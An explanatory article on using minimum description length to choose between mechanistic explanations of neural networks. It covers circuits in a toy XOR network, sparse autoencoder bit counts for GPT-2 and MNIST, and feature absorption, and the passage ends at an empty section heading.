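# Choosing between mechanistic explanations of neural networks by description length

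## What does it mean to prefer the shortest explanation of a network?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts compute its outputs. Minimum description length (MDL) is a statistical principle for choosing the hypothesis that takes the fewest bits to write down, counting both the hypothesis itself and whatever it leaves unexplained. Several explanations can fit the same network equally well, so some interpretability researchers use MDL to choose between them.

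Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed how large this problem gets, using a network small enough to search completely. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Then they listed every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output, ran each part with the rest removed, and found 85 that still computed XOR without error. For each of these, they looked for ways to read the neurons as logic gates (this neuron computes OR, that one AND) that agreed with the neurons' actual values. They found an average of 535.8 readings per part, or 45,543 in all.

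Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from two recipes for building XOR out of simpler gates and searching for groups of neurons that act like each recipe's intermediate steps. To match, altering a step in the recipe and altering the corresponding neurons had to change the output in the same way. Both recipes fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether, so this approach did not yield a single explanation either. When the team widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of gate readings per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of readings, but only up to about four gates. All of these are toy networks, and the team leaves open whether large language models also have many competing explanations.

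Someone who only wants to predict or steer a network can use any explanation that works for that purpose, and Méloux and colleagues consider this a respectable position. Anyone who wants to know which computation the network performs needs a further rule for choosing between explanations. Simplicity is the natural candidate, but Méloux and colleagues are sceptical of it. It seems odd to them to reject an entirely different explanation because it involves one more neuron, and in their experiments simplicity did not single out one explanation. Minimum description length (MDL) makes the idea of simplicity more exact by counting the bits needed to describe every part of an explanation and to correct its errors.

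### The parts of a network

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Training sets the network's *weights*, which are numbers that stay the same for every input. The *activations* are the intermediate numbers that the layers produce for a particular input. Many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated things, so interpretability researchers look for *features* instead of interpreting neurons one by one. In most of this work, a feature is a direction in the space of activations that represents one property of the input, and it usually involves many neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines features more broadly, to include curved shapes as well as straight directions.

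It is not established why neurons have several meanings. The leading idea is *superposition*, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share neurons and cannot all lie at right angles to one another. Barez and colleagues are careful to call this a hypothesis. Superposition would produce neurons with several meanings, but such neurons can also arise when a layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

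A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second, simpler network that separates the features of the network being studied by learning to reconstruct its activations. For each input, it selects a few directions from a large dictionary, multiplies each by a strength, and adds them up. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many directions. The resulting features are often easier to interpret than neurons, but they are not the only possible way to divide up the activations, so *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) calls them underdetermined.

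A *circuit* is a part of the network's computational graph that someone claims is responsible for a given behaviour. Its nodes may be neurons, larger components or features, and its edges show which node feeds which. The 85 parts that each computed XOR on their own are circuits.

### Counting bits

A code assigns a string of 0s and 1s to each possible message. There are only two strings of length one and four of length two. Even fewer short strings can be used if the receiver must know where each message ends, because then no string in the code can be the beginning of another. An efficient code therefore gives its short strings to likely messages. Suppose a source emits the letter a half of the time, and b and c a quarter of the time each. The code a = 0, b = 10, c = 11 uses one bit for a and two bits each for b and c, an average of 1.5 bits per letter.

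An efficient code gives an outcome of probability p a string of about −log₂ p bits. A probability of one half gives one bit, a quarter gives two, and one in a thousand gives about ten. The average of these lengths, −Σ p log₂ p, is the *entropy* of the source, the shortest average any code can reach. A code built for the wrong probabilities has a longer average. Theorists let the lengths be fractions, since rounding adds at most one bit to an entire message.

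MDL in its original form uses a *two-part code*. A sender first transmits a hypothesis H, then transmits the data D with the help of H. The cost is

L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis and L(D | H) is the length of the data once the receiver has the hypothesis. If H gives the data a probability, then L(D | H) = −log₂ P(D | H), so a hypothesis that predicts well leaves little to send. The best hypothesis is the one with the smallest sum.

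Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* uses the example of a 10,000-bit sequence, like the tosses of a biased coin, in which roughly a fifth of the bits are 1s. Sent raw, the sequence takes 10,000 bits. If the receiver has been told that the chance of a 1 is 0.2, the sender can use a better code, which uses log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits for each 1 and 0.32 bits for each 0. With exactly 2,000 ones and 8,000 zeros, the sequence then takes 2,000 × 2.32 + 8,000 × 0.32 bits, or about 7,219 when calculated from unrounded code lengths. The total description length is this figure plus the bits needed to state the bias.

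| Message | Stating the bias | Sending the tosses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sequence | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Exact number of 1s first (0 to 10,000) | 13.3 | 7,219.3 | 7,232.6 |
| Bias to the nearest hundredth first | 6.7 | 7,219.3 | 7,225.9 |

The last row gives the shortest description because it states the bias only as precisely as the data warrant. Grünwald explains that for n tosses, the useful spacing between candidate values is about 1/√n, which is one hundredth for 10,000 tosses. For a sequence of ten tosses with two 1s, the tosses take 7.2 bits given the bias, and the count of 1s (anything from 0 to 10) takes 3.5. The total of 10.7 bits is longer than the 10 bits of the raw sequence, so stating the bias doesn't shorten the description of so few tosses.

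Code lengths correspond to probabilities, so an explanation that is k bits shorter than another is favored by odds of 2ᵏ to 1. This partly answers the complaint about the extra neuron. In a network with six hidden neurons, naming one more of them takes at most log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, which shifts the odds by at most a factor of six. A slightly better fit could outweigh that mild preference. Grünwald argues that choosing simple hypotheses when data are few is a strategy that can work well even where the truth is complicated, and he warns against mistaking it for a belief that the world is simple.

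A description length is meaningful only if we fix the *description language* before seeing the sequence. Otherwise, anyone could design a code that represents that sequence with the single bit "1". The description language consists of the available primitives and the rule that assigns them lengths in bits.

### The shortest program, and what people use instead

The most flexible description language is a general-purpose programming language. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of some data is the length of the shortest program that prints the data and then stops. The sequence 0001 repeated 2,500 times has very low complexity because a one-line loop prints it. A record of 10,000 fair coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to 10,000 bits, because fewer than one such sequence in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits, whatever programming language is used.

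No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every input. Trying all programs from the shortest upward fails because some never halt, and no general test can tell which ones. Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning Using Minimum Description Length*, describe practical MDL as a solution to the computability problem. It replaces the Turing-complete language with a weaker one in which finding the shortest description is feasible.

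A weaker language misses some patterns. The coin language above can describe the repeated 0001 only as a sequence with one quarter 1s, which takes about 8,113 bits, while the loop takes a few dozen characters. Choosing a restricted language therefore means deciding in advance which regularities can shorten a description, and the theory only partly guides that choice. The data term has one natural code, the −log₂ P above, but Grünwald finds no comparable guidance for the hypothesis term in the simple two-part version of MDL. The difficulty is acute for neural networks because their weights are real numbers. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) points out that a sender must round the weights to some precision, and that the precision chosen affects the balance between the two terms.

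Ray Solomonoff proposed inference by shortest program in 1964, and Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently developed the same notion of complexity in the same decade. Jorma Rissanen turned the idea into a statistical method in *Modeling by the Shortest Data Description* (1978). Grünwald and Roos, in *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019), credit that paper with coining the name MDL and introducing the two-part code for statistical models with adjustable parameters. Later versions replace the two parts with a single code for a whole family of hypotheses. Interpretability work has mostly kept the two-part code because the hypothesis in it is what people want to read.

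Neural network researchers were using MDL by 1993, when Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp trained networks to predict well while keeping the encoding of their weights short. *Autoencoders, Minimum Description Length and Helmholtz Free Energy* (Hinton and Zemel, 1993) applied the principle to activations. An autoencoder turns an input into a code vector and then rebuilds the input from it. Hinton and Zemel trained theirs to minimise the total bits needed to describe the code vector and the error in the rebuilt input. They found that this total is smallest when the autoencoder chooses the code vector at random, with probabilities that depend on how many bits each possible vector takes to describe the input. Computing those probabilities exactly takes exponential time when the code spreads information over many units, so they used an approximation that gives an upper limit on the description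 length. A modern SAE also has to limit both its active features and its remaining error, although its usual training objective does not count them in bits.

### What there is to encode

Rissanen's statistician has a limited sample from a source that nobody can inspect, whereas an interpretability researcher can read every weight of the network and run it on as many inputs as the budget allows, getting the same answer each time. The researcher therefore has to choose what to treat as the "data" in the two-part code. They may be the network's activations, its weights or its behaviour, and the choice changes what counts as a good explanation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) raises this difficulty in a section heading, "Interpretability demands Minimum Description Length, but of what kind of description?"

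If the message encodes the activations, the hypothesis is a dictionary of features, and the second part of the message lists, for each input, which features are active, how strongly, and the remaining error. Capturing a regularity in the activations can shorten the message even if the rest of the network never uses that regularity. This is a practical risk, as Barez and colleagues warn that many features extracted by SAEs may play no causal role.

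Encoding the weights ties the explanation to the parameters the network computes with. Bushnaq and colleagues split the weights of a small language model into *parameter components*, weight vectors that add up to the original weights. If the sum is exact, there is no error to encode, so the description has to be shortened in some other way. They look for simple components, as few as possible of which matter on any one input. Removing the others, in any combination, should preserve the output. This shortens the description of which weights the network needs for a given input, but not necessarily the full list of weights.

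When the data are a network's behaviour, the hypothesis is a circuit or an algorithm, and the second part of the description encodes the outputs it fails to predict. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) explain in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that cross-entropy, the standard training loss for a classifier, is the number of bits needed to send the correct labels to a receiver who has the model. If the labels are a network's own outputs and the model is an explanation of that network, the cross-entropy measures how much of the network's behaviour the explanation leaves unaccounted for.

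The XOR network shows that this last choice can be a poor one for someone who wants a mechanism. Its behaviour on the four clean inputs is a table of four bits. Each of the 85 circuits reproduces the table, so they all have the same data term and only the lengths of their descriptions can separate them. But a language that uses one bit per connection to say whether it belongs to the circuit needs 18 bits for the network's 18 connections. The shortest description of the behaviour is therefore the table itself, which doesn't show how the network computes it. A language model accepts too many inputs to tabulate, so a mechanism is more likely to shorten the description of its behaviour. But a different mechanism with the same outputs would still have the same data term. To distinguish the two, the message has to include information about the inside of the network.

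### Describing a network and explaining it

A network can be compressed without being explained. Lan and colleagues write each weight as a fraction and encode the sign, the numerator and the denominator, so the weight +2/5 takes 13 bits: one for the sign, five for the 2 and seven for the 5. A weight whose fraction has a large numerator or denominator takes more bits, even if it is close to zero. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) use this scheme to measure the description length of whole networks. One network they built by hand to predict nested addition formulas took 967 bits. An evolutionary search that minimised total description length reduced it to 431 bits, with practically the same loss on test strings (3.94 against 3.96).

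A network with few parts can still take many bits to describe, because in principle a single weight could store an entire body of text in its digits. Interpretability researchers face the same problem when they count active features or the neurons in a circuit, since even a few of these can hold a great deal of information.

That experiment shrank the network, but nobody learned from the resulting 431 bits how it keeps track of the brackets. Compression may even make that harder to find out. If superposition is real, packing many features into few neurons saves space but makes each neuron difficult to interpret.

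Lan and colleagues hand-built a recurrent network that recognises strings of a's followed by equally many b's. The network keeps a running count of a's against b's in its memory. This one-sentence description is far shorter than the weights and explains why the network handles strings of any length, but it isn't enough to rebuild the weights. Whether that omission is a fault depends on which of the three kinds of data the explanation was supposed to cover.

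*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) aims to reduce the description length of the explanation itself, using computable measures of faithfulness and complexity as proxies. This is closer to the goal of interpretability than compressing the weights, but it requires the explanation to be in a language people can think in, which MDL in statistics does not. Barez and colleagues describe the field as largely concerned with understanding that humans can reason about, and they cite recent doubts about whether every meaningful computation in a network has a faithful description in human terms.

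## How many bits does a dictionary of features save?

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) treats the list of active features that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces for each activation vector as a message, and measures its length in bits. In the paper's setup, a sender wants to give a friend a copy of a network's activations, within an agreed error. The sender runs each activation vector through the SAE's encoder and transmits the active features with their strengths. The sender also transmits the decoder, which is the dictionary of feature directions, so that the friend can rebuild an approximation of each vector.

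The description length of an SAE is the total number of bits in the feature lists and the decoder. This is a two-part code, except that the sender never transmits the remaining error. Instead, the sender and receiver fix a tolerance in advance. The tolerance can limit either the squared difference between the original and rebuilt activations or how much worse the network's predictions become when the rebuilt activations replace the originals. Ayonrinde and colleagues prefer the SAE with the shortest description among those that stay within the tolerance.

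### The message for one token

A language model reads text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces one activation vector per token. Suppose that the dictionary has D features and that L0 of them are active on a given token. Picking one entry from a list of D takes log₂ D bits. Giving its strength, rounded to one of 2ᴮ values, takes another B bits. The message for the token is therefore about

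L0 × (B + log₂ D)

bits long. Ayonrinde and colleagues apply this to an SAE that Joseph Bloom trained on the eighth layer of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Its dictionary has 25,000 features, of which 65 are active on an average token. With 7 bits per strength, the message takes 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits.

This formula is an upper bound. It includes bits for the order of the list, which the friend doesn't need, and it gives rare and common features names of the same length. Ayonrinde and colleagues also give an entropy version that avoids both kinds of waste. For each feature i, the sender counts how often its rounded strength takes each value α, with zero as one of the values. If pᵢ(α) is that frequency, an efficient code takes an average of

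Σᵢ Σ_α −pᵢ(α) log₂ pᵢ(α)

bits per token, which is the sum of the entropies of all the features. A feature that is nearly always off adds very little. For the GPT-2 SAE, the worst case is that all 25,000 features are equally common and all strengths equally likely. Even then, the entropy version comes to about 1,107 bits: 652 to identify the active features and 455 for their strengths.

The sender could instead skip the SAE and transmit the 768 raw activations, which at 7 bits each would take 5,376 bits. An SAE's strengths fit in 7 bits because they are never negative, so rounding to 8 bits leaves the sign bit unused. Raw activations can be negative, so they need the eighth bit, which raises their total to 6,144. But they may tolerate coarser rounding. *How Small Can We Go?* (2026) found that rounding stored activations to 4 bits per number, after rescaling each dimension separately, changed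 the features an SAE learned from them less than retraining the SAE from a different random starting point did. Even at 4 bits each, the raw activations would take 3,072 bits per token, more than twice the SAE's total.

Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider an extremely sparse code, a *one-hot* dictionary. It has a separate row for every possible activation vector, so exactly one feature is active on each token. Bloom trained his SAEs on sequences of 128 tokens, and GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are 50,257¹²⁸ possible sequences. Specifying one takes 128 × log₂ 50,257, or 1,999 bits.

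| Code | Calculation | Bits per token | Bits for the decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 65 × (7 + 14.6) | 1,405 | 134 million |
| One-hot dictionary | 1 × (7 + 1,999) | 2,006 | about 10⁶⁰⁵ |
| Raw activations | 768 × 7 | 5,376 | none |

*Interpretability as Compression* gives 13,993 bits for the one-hot dictionary, which is 7 × 1,999. Its formula adds the 7 instead of multiplying by it, because the sender names one row and gives one strength. When a reader asked about the figure in the discussion under the forum version, one of the researchers replied that the factor of 7 stood for the bits in a rounded number, and that 1,999 bits would still be more than the SAE's 1,405. That comparison is correct, but with the smaller figure the one-hot dictionary also takes fewer bits than the raw activations, whereas with the printed figure it takes far more.

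Even the lead over the SAE depends on the unrealistic assumption that all token sequences are equally likely. Real text is much more predictable. A code that averaged 8 bits per token would identify a 128-token sequence in 1,024 bits, fewer than either total for the SAE.

### The cost of the decoder

Ayonrinde and colleagues leave the decoder out of all these totals because the sender transmits it only once, while the feature lists grow with the number of tokens, so with enough data the decoder's share becomes negligible. This reasoning holds for the GPT-2 SAE. Its decoder has 25,000 directions of 768 numbers each, which at 7 bits per number take about 134 million bits. Each token saves 3,971 bits compared with raw activations, so the total savings exceed the decoder's size after about 34,000 tokens, or about 32,000 if the numbers in both the decoder and the raw activations include a sign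 bit. Over a billion tokens, the decoder adds only 0.13 bits per token.

The argument fails for the one-hot dictionary, which grows with the data. A smaller version of it could have rows only for the vectors the sender needs to transmit. For a billion tokens, identifying a row takes 30 bits, and the strength takes 7 more. The formula without the decoder therefore gives a code of 37 bits per token, about 38 times shorter than the SAE's. But this dictionary is a copy of the data. Each row is a vector of 768 numbers that takes 5,376 bits to send, so with one row per token the full code takes 5,413 bits per token, slightly more than sending the raw activations. Including the decoder term rules out this dictionary, however large the dataset.

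Ayonrinde and colleagues write that their approach can typically discount such solutions, and they add in a footnote to the forum version that this depends on the tolerance and the dataset. It also depends on including the decoder in the bit count whenever the dictionary size is being chosen.

### Errors that the message leaves out

The SAE's reconstructions capture 93% of the variance of the original activations, while the other two codes lose nothing except through rounding. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison slightly unfair, but the effect is larger than "slightly" suggests. Rate-distortion theory relates the length of a message to the error allowed in it. If the error may be 7% of the variance, a good code that encodes many vectors together needs at most ½ log₂(1/0.07) = 1.92 bits per number. That is 1,473 bits for 768 numbers, and correlations between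 the numbers would reduce it further.

A dense code allowed the same error as the SAE would therefore need at most 1,473 bits. The SAE needs 1,405 bits by the simple formula and at most 1,107 by the entropy version. Most of the nearly fourfold saving in the GPT-2 example comes from comparing the SAE's rough copy of the activations with a precise one.

Codes that aren't designed to be readable can be much shorter than an SAE's. *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026) used a learned code to compress GPT-2's activations partway through the network. At one point in the network, 150 bits per token kept the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, as low as the uncompressed 12,288 bits did. Those 150 bits are less than a ninth of the 1,405 in the SAE example, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because they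 use different measures of error. An interpretability researcher who cared only about message length would have little reason to use an SAE.

### Why the features have to add up

Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a condition that has nothing to do with length. They require *independent additivity*, which means that the explanation of several active features together is approximately the sum of their separate explanations:

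e(z₁ + z₂ + …) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …

Here zᵢ is the activation of feature i and e gives its explanation. "Sum" means ordinary addition when the explanations are activation vectors, and it can mean stringing adjectives together when they are verbal descriptions, as in "a big, blue, bouncy ball".

The argument for requiring features to be independent is that human working memory is limited. A dictionary of 25,000 features contains about 312 million pairs, and far more combinations of three or more. If the meaning of each feature depended on which others were active, nobody could learn enough combinations to understand even one feature. When features are independent, a researcher can study one by looking at the inputs that activate it, or by changing its strength and observing the effect, without keeping track of the rest.

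An ordinary SAE satisfies the condition because its decoder is linear, so each active feature adds its own vector to the result regardless of the other features. A nonlinear decoder could compress the activations further, but the effect of one feature might then depend on all the others. Ayonrinde and colleagues exclude such decoders, however short their messages. Description length therefore only chooses among codes that already suit human readers, and features are preferred over something like the 150-bit code because of the added condition.

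Because of independent additivity, the entropy version also sums the entropies of the features as if they were statistically independent. When features tend to be active together, a code that used this correlation would be shorter, but its reader would have to interpret those features jointly.

Independent additivity is a condition on the decoder and implies little about the network. A linear decoder guarantees that the feature vectors add up to the rebuilt activation, but not that each vector has a single meaning or that later layers respond to each feature separately. Ayonrinde and colleagues distinguish independent additivity from the hypothesis that a network's true features combine by addition.

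### Choosing a dictionary for handwritten digits

To choose an SAE by description length, Ayonrinde and colleagues propose the following procedure:

1. Set a tolerance for the error.
2. Train a range of SAEs, with different dictionary sizes and different values of L0, that stay within the tolerance.
3. Round the feature strengths more and more coarsely until the error exceeds the tolerance, to find how much precision they need.
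4. Work out how often each rounded strength occurs for each feature, and compute the total entropy.
5. Choose the SAE with the smallest total.

The experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The SAEs reconstructed the images, so the experiment tests the procedure without another network's activations. The tolerance was a mean squared error of 0.0150 on test images. Rounding each nonzero strength to about 5 bits changed the error by roughly 0.0001, about as much as the error varied between SAEs.

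Among SAEs with the same error, the narrowest and widest dictionaries had long descriptions. Narrow dictionaries needed many active features per image, and their description length grew in proportion to L0, mostly because of the bits needed to encode feature strengths. Their features were small fragments that could belong to many digits, or diffuse patterns like those from principal component analysis. Wide dictionaries needed few active features, but identifying each one took more bits, and the features looked like whole digits copied from the dataset. A dictionary of intermediate width gave the shortest description, and its features were longer line segments, like pen strokes, that several digits could share.

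This is the most encouraging result for the proposal, because the shortest code is the one that a person would probably find most natural. But the evidence that the features are meaningful is only a visual comparison of features from a few SAEs, on one simple dataset. The calculation also leaves out the decoder, which matters more here than for GPT-2. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so at 5 bits per number each feature direction takes 3,920 bits. Spread over the 60,000 training images, every thousand features add about 65 bits per image. Including the decoder would favour narrower dictionaries and could move the minimum.

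The best dictionary may also depend on the error tolerance. In the forum discussion of *Interpretability as Compression*, a reader asked whether the best SAE might change with the number of bits available to the sender. One of the researchers expected this to happen when all features use the same precision, though the team had not tested it rigorously. If it does, the procedure gives no single best dictionary until someone decides how much error is acceptable. The procedure also takes a lot of compute, because it requires training many SAEs and discarding all but one. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest that future work could add the entropy directly to the training objective.

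### Anthropic's earlier bit count

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic had tried a related count the year before, in "Features as The Simplest Factorization", one of the informal notes in *Circuits Updates* (May 2023). Anyone who trains a dictionary has to choose its size without knowing how many features there really are. A dictionary that is too small misses some features, and one that is too large may break one true feature into several. To address this, the note proposes to define features as the simplest factorisation of the activations.

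This approach approximates a matrix of activations A as the product of a sparse matrix S of feature strengths and a dictionary D. The team grouped the entries of each matrix into a histogram with 100 bins, used it to estimate the probability of each entry, and added up the resulting code lengths. The total includes the code length of the dictionary, which Ayonrinde and colleagues later dropped.

The team tested the idea on artificial data whose true features were known. They generated sparse vectors, projected them at random into 32 dimensions, and trained dictionaries of various sizes to recover the original entries. When they plotted the error against the total information, the curve "bounced" where the dictionary had as many features as the process that generated the data. Dictionaries of that size gave the best trade-off between error and information and also matched the true features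 most closely. Anthropic suggested that finding such a bounce in real data would be significant evidence that "real features" exist. It asked readers to treat the notes like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

Five months later, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, the same group (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) trained SAEs on the activations of a transformer, the standard type of language model, with a single layer and 512 neurons to explain. They had hoped to use total information to identify the best dictionary, but a lower total did not generally go with features that seemed more interpretable or were sparser. An SAE with hundreds of active features per token and a low error could have a lower total than a sparser one. The team went back to reading the features, checking how often they were active, measuring the error and testing on toy models.

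Ayonrinde and colleagues regard the minimum in their MNIST experiment as a similar bounce, but in real rather than synthetic data. They also hold the error fixed, so a dense SAE can't make up for its many active features by being more accurate. This may remove part of the problem Bricken and colleagues ran into, but we can't tell from MNIST whether it removes enough for a language model.

### Bit counts since 2024

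Little published work from 2025 and 2026 trains or ranks language-model SAEs by counting bits. The most complete recent count concerns a vision model. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, argue that many concepts occupy a small region with several dimensions, such as the circle of possible orientations of a curve, and that SAEs break these regions into separate directions. They group the directions of a dictionary into blocks that are active or inactive as a whole. If k of G blocks are active on a token, and the sender transmits N tokens in all, their description length is

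log₂ C(G, k) + code + residual + dictionary / N,

where C(G, k) is the number of ways to choose k blocks out of G. The code gives the position within each active block, and the residual is what the blocks fail to capture. This count includes both the decoder and the remaining error, up to a limit that the team derived from the activations' uses. They rounded the activations of the vision model DINOv3 more and more coarsely and fed them to simple classifiers trained beforehand. Image classification and segmentation hardly suffered until the rounded activations captured less than about 80% of the original variance. Estimating depth was more demanding and needed about 90%.

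Blocks shorten the message mainly because one label can identify several directions. Choosing 64 directions out of 32,768 takes about 664 bits. If the same dictionary consists of 8,192 blocks of four directions, choosing 16 blocks takes about 164 bits. Fel and colleagues found that, when an error of up to 20% of the variance was allowed, blocks described the activations in fewer bits than an SAE for every dictionary size and number of active blocks they tried. The shortest descriptions used blocks of two to four directions. This is evidence that ordinary SAEs miss some structure in DINOv3's activations. It also means that the preferred units change with the code, since the alternatives here are all dictionaries with linear decoders.

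Other papers use related calculations for different purposes. *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) measures the size of messages between AI systems by multiplying the number of active features by the bits needed for an index and a value, as in the formula for GPT-2. With a dictionary of 4,096 entries, each index takes 12 bits. *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation* (2025) and *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) interpret their training objectives as description lengths. The objectives include a penalty for each dictionary entry that is used at all, which plays the role of the decoder term. These penalties are proportional to code lengths at best, so they don't give a count in bits.

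Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, study SAEs for language models and use the picture of a sender and a receiver. But they measure the length of the message by L0, the number of active features, instead of bits, and they assume that both parties already have the SAE, so the decoder adds nothing to the length. Their main result is that a short, accurate message can still consist of features with mixed meanings. If two concepts often occur together, an SAE can represent both with one active feature instead of two. In their simplified model, an SAE that must keep its number of active features low will therefore combine concepts that occur together often enough. Any SAE with only single-concept features then needs more active features to reach the same accuracy. Experiments with 20 artificial concepts in six dimensions showed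 the same trade-off.

Counting bits still favors merging features that occur together. If two features are active on the same 1% of tokens, the entropy formula gives 0.16 bits per token for the pair and 0.08 for a single merged feature. Independent additivity doesn't prevent the merger either, because a merged feature can be added to the others just as a pure one can.

Mencattini and colleagues also use their theory to check existing measures of interpretability on SAEs for Gemma, a family of language models from Google. They reason that features should become purer when an SAE may use more active features and make larger errors, so they compare pairs of SAEs in which one is at least as sparse and at least as accurate as the other. On SAEs with a fixed number of active features, AutoInterp, which uses a language model to judge the features, contradicted the theory's prediction in 89% of these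 comparisons. But the theory applies to the best possible SAE within each limit, and the check uses SAEs as they came out of training. A badly trained SAE can be both less sparse and less accurate than another without having purer features, so the check gives weaker grounds for distrusting AutoInterp than the 89% might suggest.

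## Do sparser features give shorter explanations?

Sparser features usually give shorter explanations, but the MNIST dictionaries with the lowest L0 did not have the shortest descriptions. Ayonrinde and colleagues also give two small examples in which the dictionary with the lowest L0 is not the one that needs the fewest bits. The features in these examples are either present or absent, with no strengths, so readers can check the arithmetic by hand.

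### Two properties and their combination

Suppose an activation vector may contain a direction v_A, a direction v_B, both or neither, and each direction is present on 10% of tokens. One dictionary has two features, A and B, which are both active when both directions are present. Another has three features, "A without B", "B without A", and "A and B" (with direction v_A + v_B), and at most one of them is active on any token. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly.

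If the sender encodes each feature separately, a feature that is present with probability p takes H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) bits per token.

| Dictionary | A and B occur together on | L0 | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features | any share of tokens | 0.20 | 2 × H(0.1) = 0.938 |
| Three features | 1% (independent) | 0.19 | 2 × H(0.09) + H(0.01) = 0.954 |
| Three features | 5% | 0.15 | 3 × H(0.05) = 0.859 |

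The three-feature dictionary has the lower L0 if A and B ever occur together. Training for low L0 will therefore favour a separate feature for a combination that the dictionary could already express. The extra feature saves bits only when the combination is common enough. If A and B are independent, no code for the pair is shorter than the two-feature code. If they occur together on 5% of tokens, A makes B much more likely, and the "A and B" feature saves bits by capturing part of this regularity. The two dictionaries give equally long descriptions when A and B occur together on about 2.5% of tokens, or a quarter of the tokens that contain A.

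Ayonrinde and colleagues offer this as a rule for telling useful feature splitting from wasteful splitting, such as dozens of features for the letter "P" in different contexts. The differences are small, though, and they depend on encoding each feature separately, since a joint code for A and B would give both dictionaries the same length. The third direction also makes the decoder longer. One GPT-2 direction takes 5,376 bits, so the saving of 0.079 bits per token in the last row offsets it only after about 68,000 tokens. If the strengths of A and B varied independently, one feature could not represent both, so splitting would also reduce accuracy.

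### A general feature and a special case

In the other example, one property implies another. Every bird is an animal, so a feature for "animal" should be active whenever a feature for "bird" is. Suppose 10% of tokens are about animals and 5% are about birds.

| Code | L0 | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| "Bird" and "animal other than a bird", encoded separately | 0.10 | 2 × H(0.05) = 0.573 |
| "Animal", then "bird" only if "animal" is active | 0.15 | H(0.1) + 0.1 × H(0.5) = 0.569 |
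| "Animal" and "bird", encoded separately | 0.15 | H(0.1) + H(0.05) = 0.755 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues compare the first two codes. Sending the parent before the child takes fewer bits even though its L0 is higher, because the sender sends nothing about birds on the 90% of tokens without animals. Their formula gives this code an L0 of p(A) + p(B|A), or 0.6. This must be a slip, because "bird" is active on 5% of all tokens, so the L0 is p(A) + p(B), or 0.15.

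The saving is only 0.004 bits per token, less than 1%, and it shrinks quickly as features become rarer. If animals and birds were each ten times rarer, the saving would be about a hundred times smaller, and most SAE features are active on far fewer than 10% of tokens.

A person would probably expect an SAE to learn the third code, which has a general feature that is active for all animals and a narrower one for birds. This code takes the most bits because "bird" already implies "animal", so encoding both repeats information. As long as the general property is present on at most half of the tokens, encoding each feature separately always takes fewer bits if "animal" is inactive on birds. Leaving birds out also lowers L0, so the two measures agree here.

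### General features that go silent

In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found such holes in language models and named the problem *feature absorption*. They tested spelling because the correct answers are known. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read a word's first letter from Gemma 2's activations. Then they compared the probes with features from Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind released for that model.

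One feature seemed to stand for "starts with S", but it stayed off for the word "short", where a feature for that word was active instead. The "short" feature's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction for S (1 would mean the same direction, 0 a right angle). That was about a fifth of the main feature's similarity, but the "short" feature was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Switching it off sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. Once the team had removed the S component from the "short" feature, switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect.

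To find the cause of absorption, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When a feature present on 5% of inputs could occur only alongside one present on 25%, the SAE's version of the general feature did not activate when the narrower one did. The team also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this situation. Counting bits separately for each feature would not have prevented absorption, because the two features take 1.098 bits per input if the general one stays on and 1.008 if it is absorbed.

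Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE the team tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more frequent in wider and sparser SAEs. The measurement covers only first letters. Even on that task it probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the general feature is completely off and one other feature clearly takes over. Not all splitting does this damage. For example, one SAE had separate features for words starting with "L" and "l", and both are still easy to recognise.

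Absorption can also lengthen the description of a feature in words, which the bit count doesn't include. Ayonrinde and colleagues treat the feature vectors and their strengths as the explanation, and note that a further step would turn them into statements in natural language. When a feature is affected by absorption, the statement "this feature means that the word starts with S" is short but false. A true statement would have to list the exceptions and could become very long.

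### Whether there is a right dictionary size

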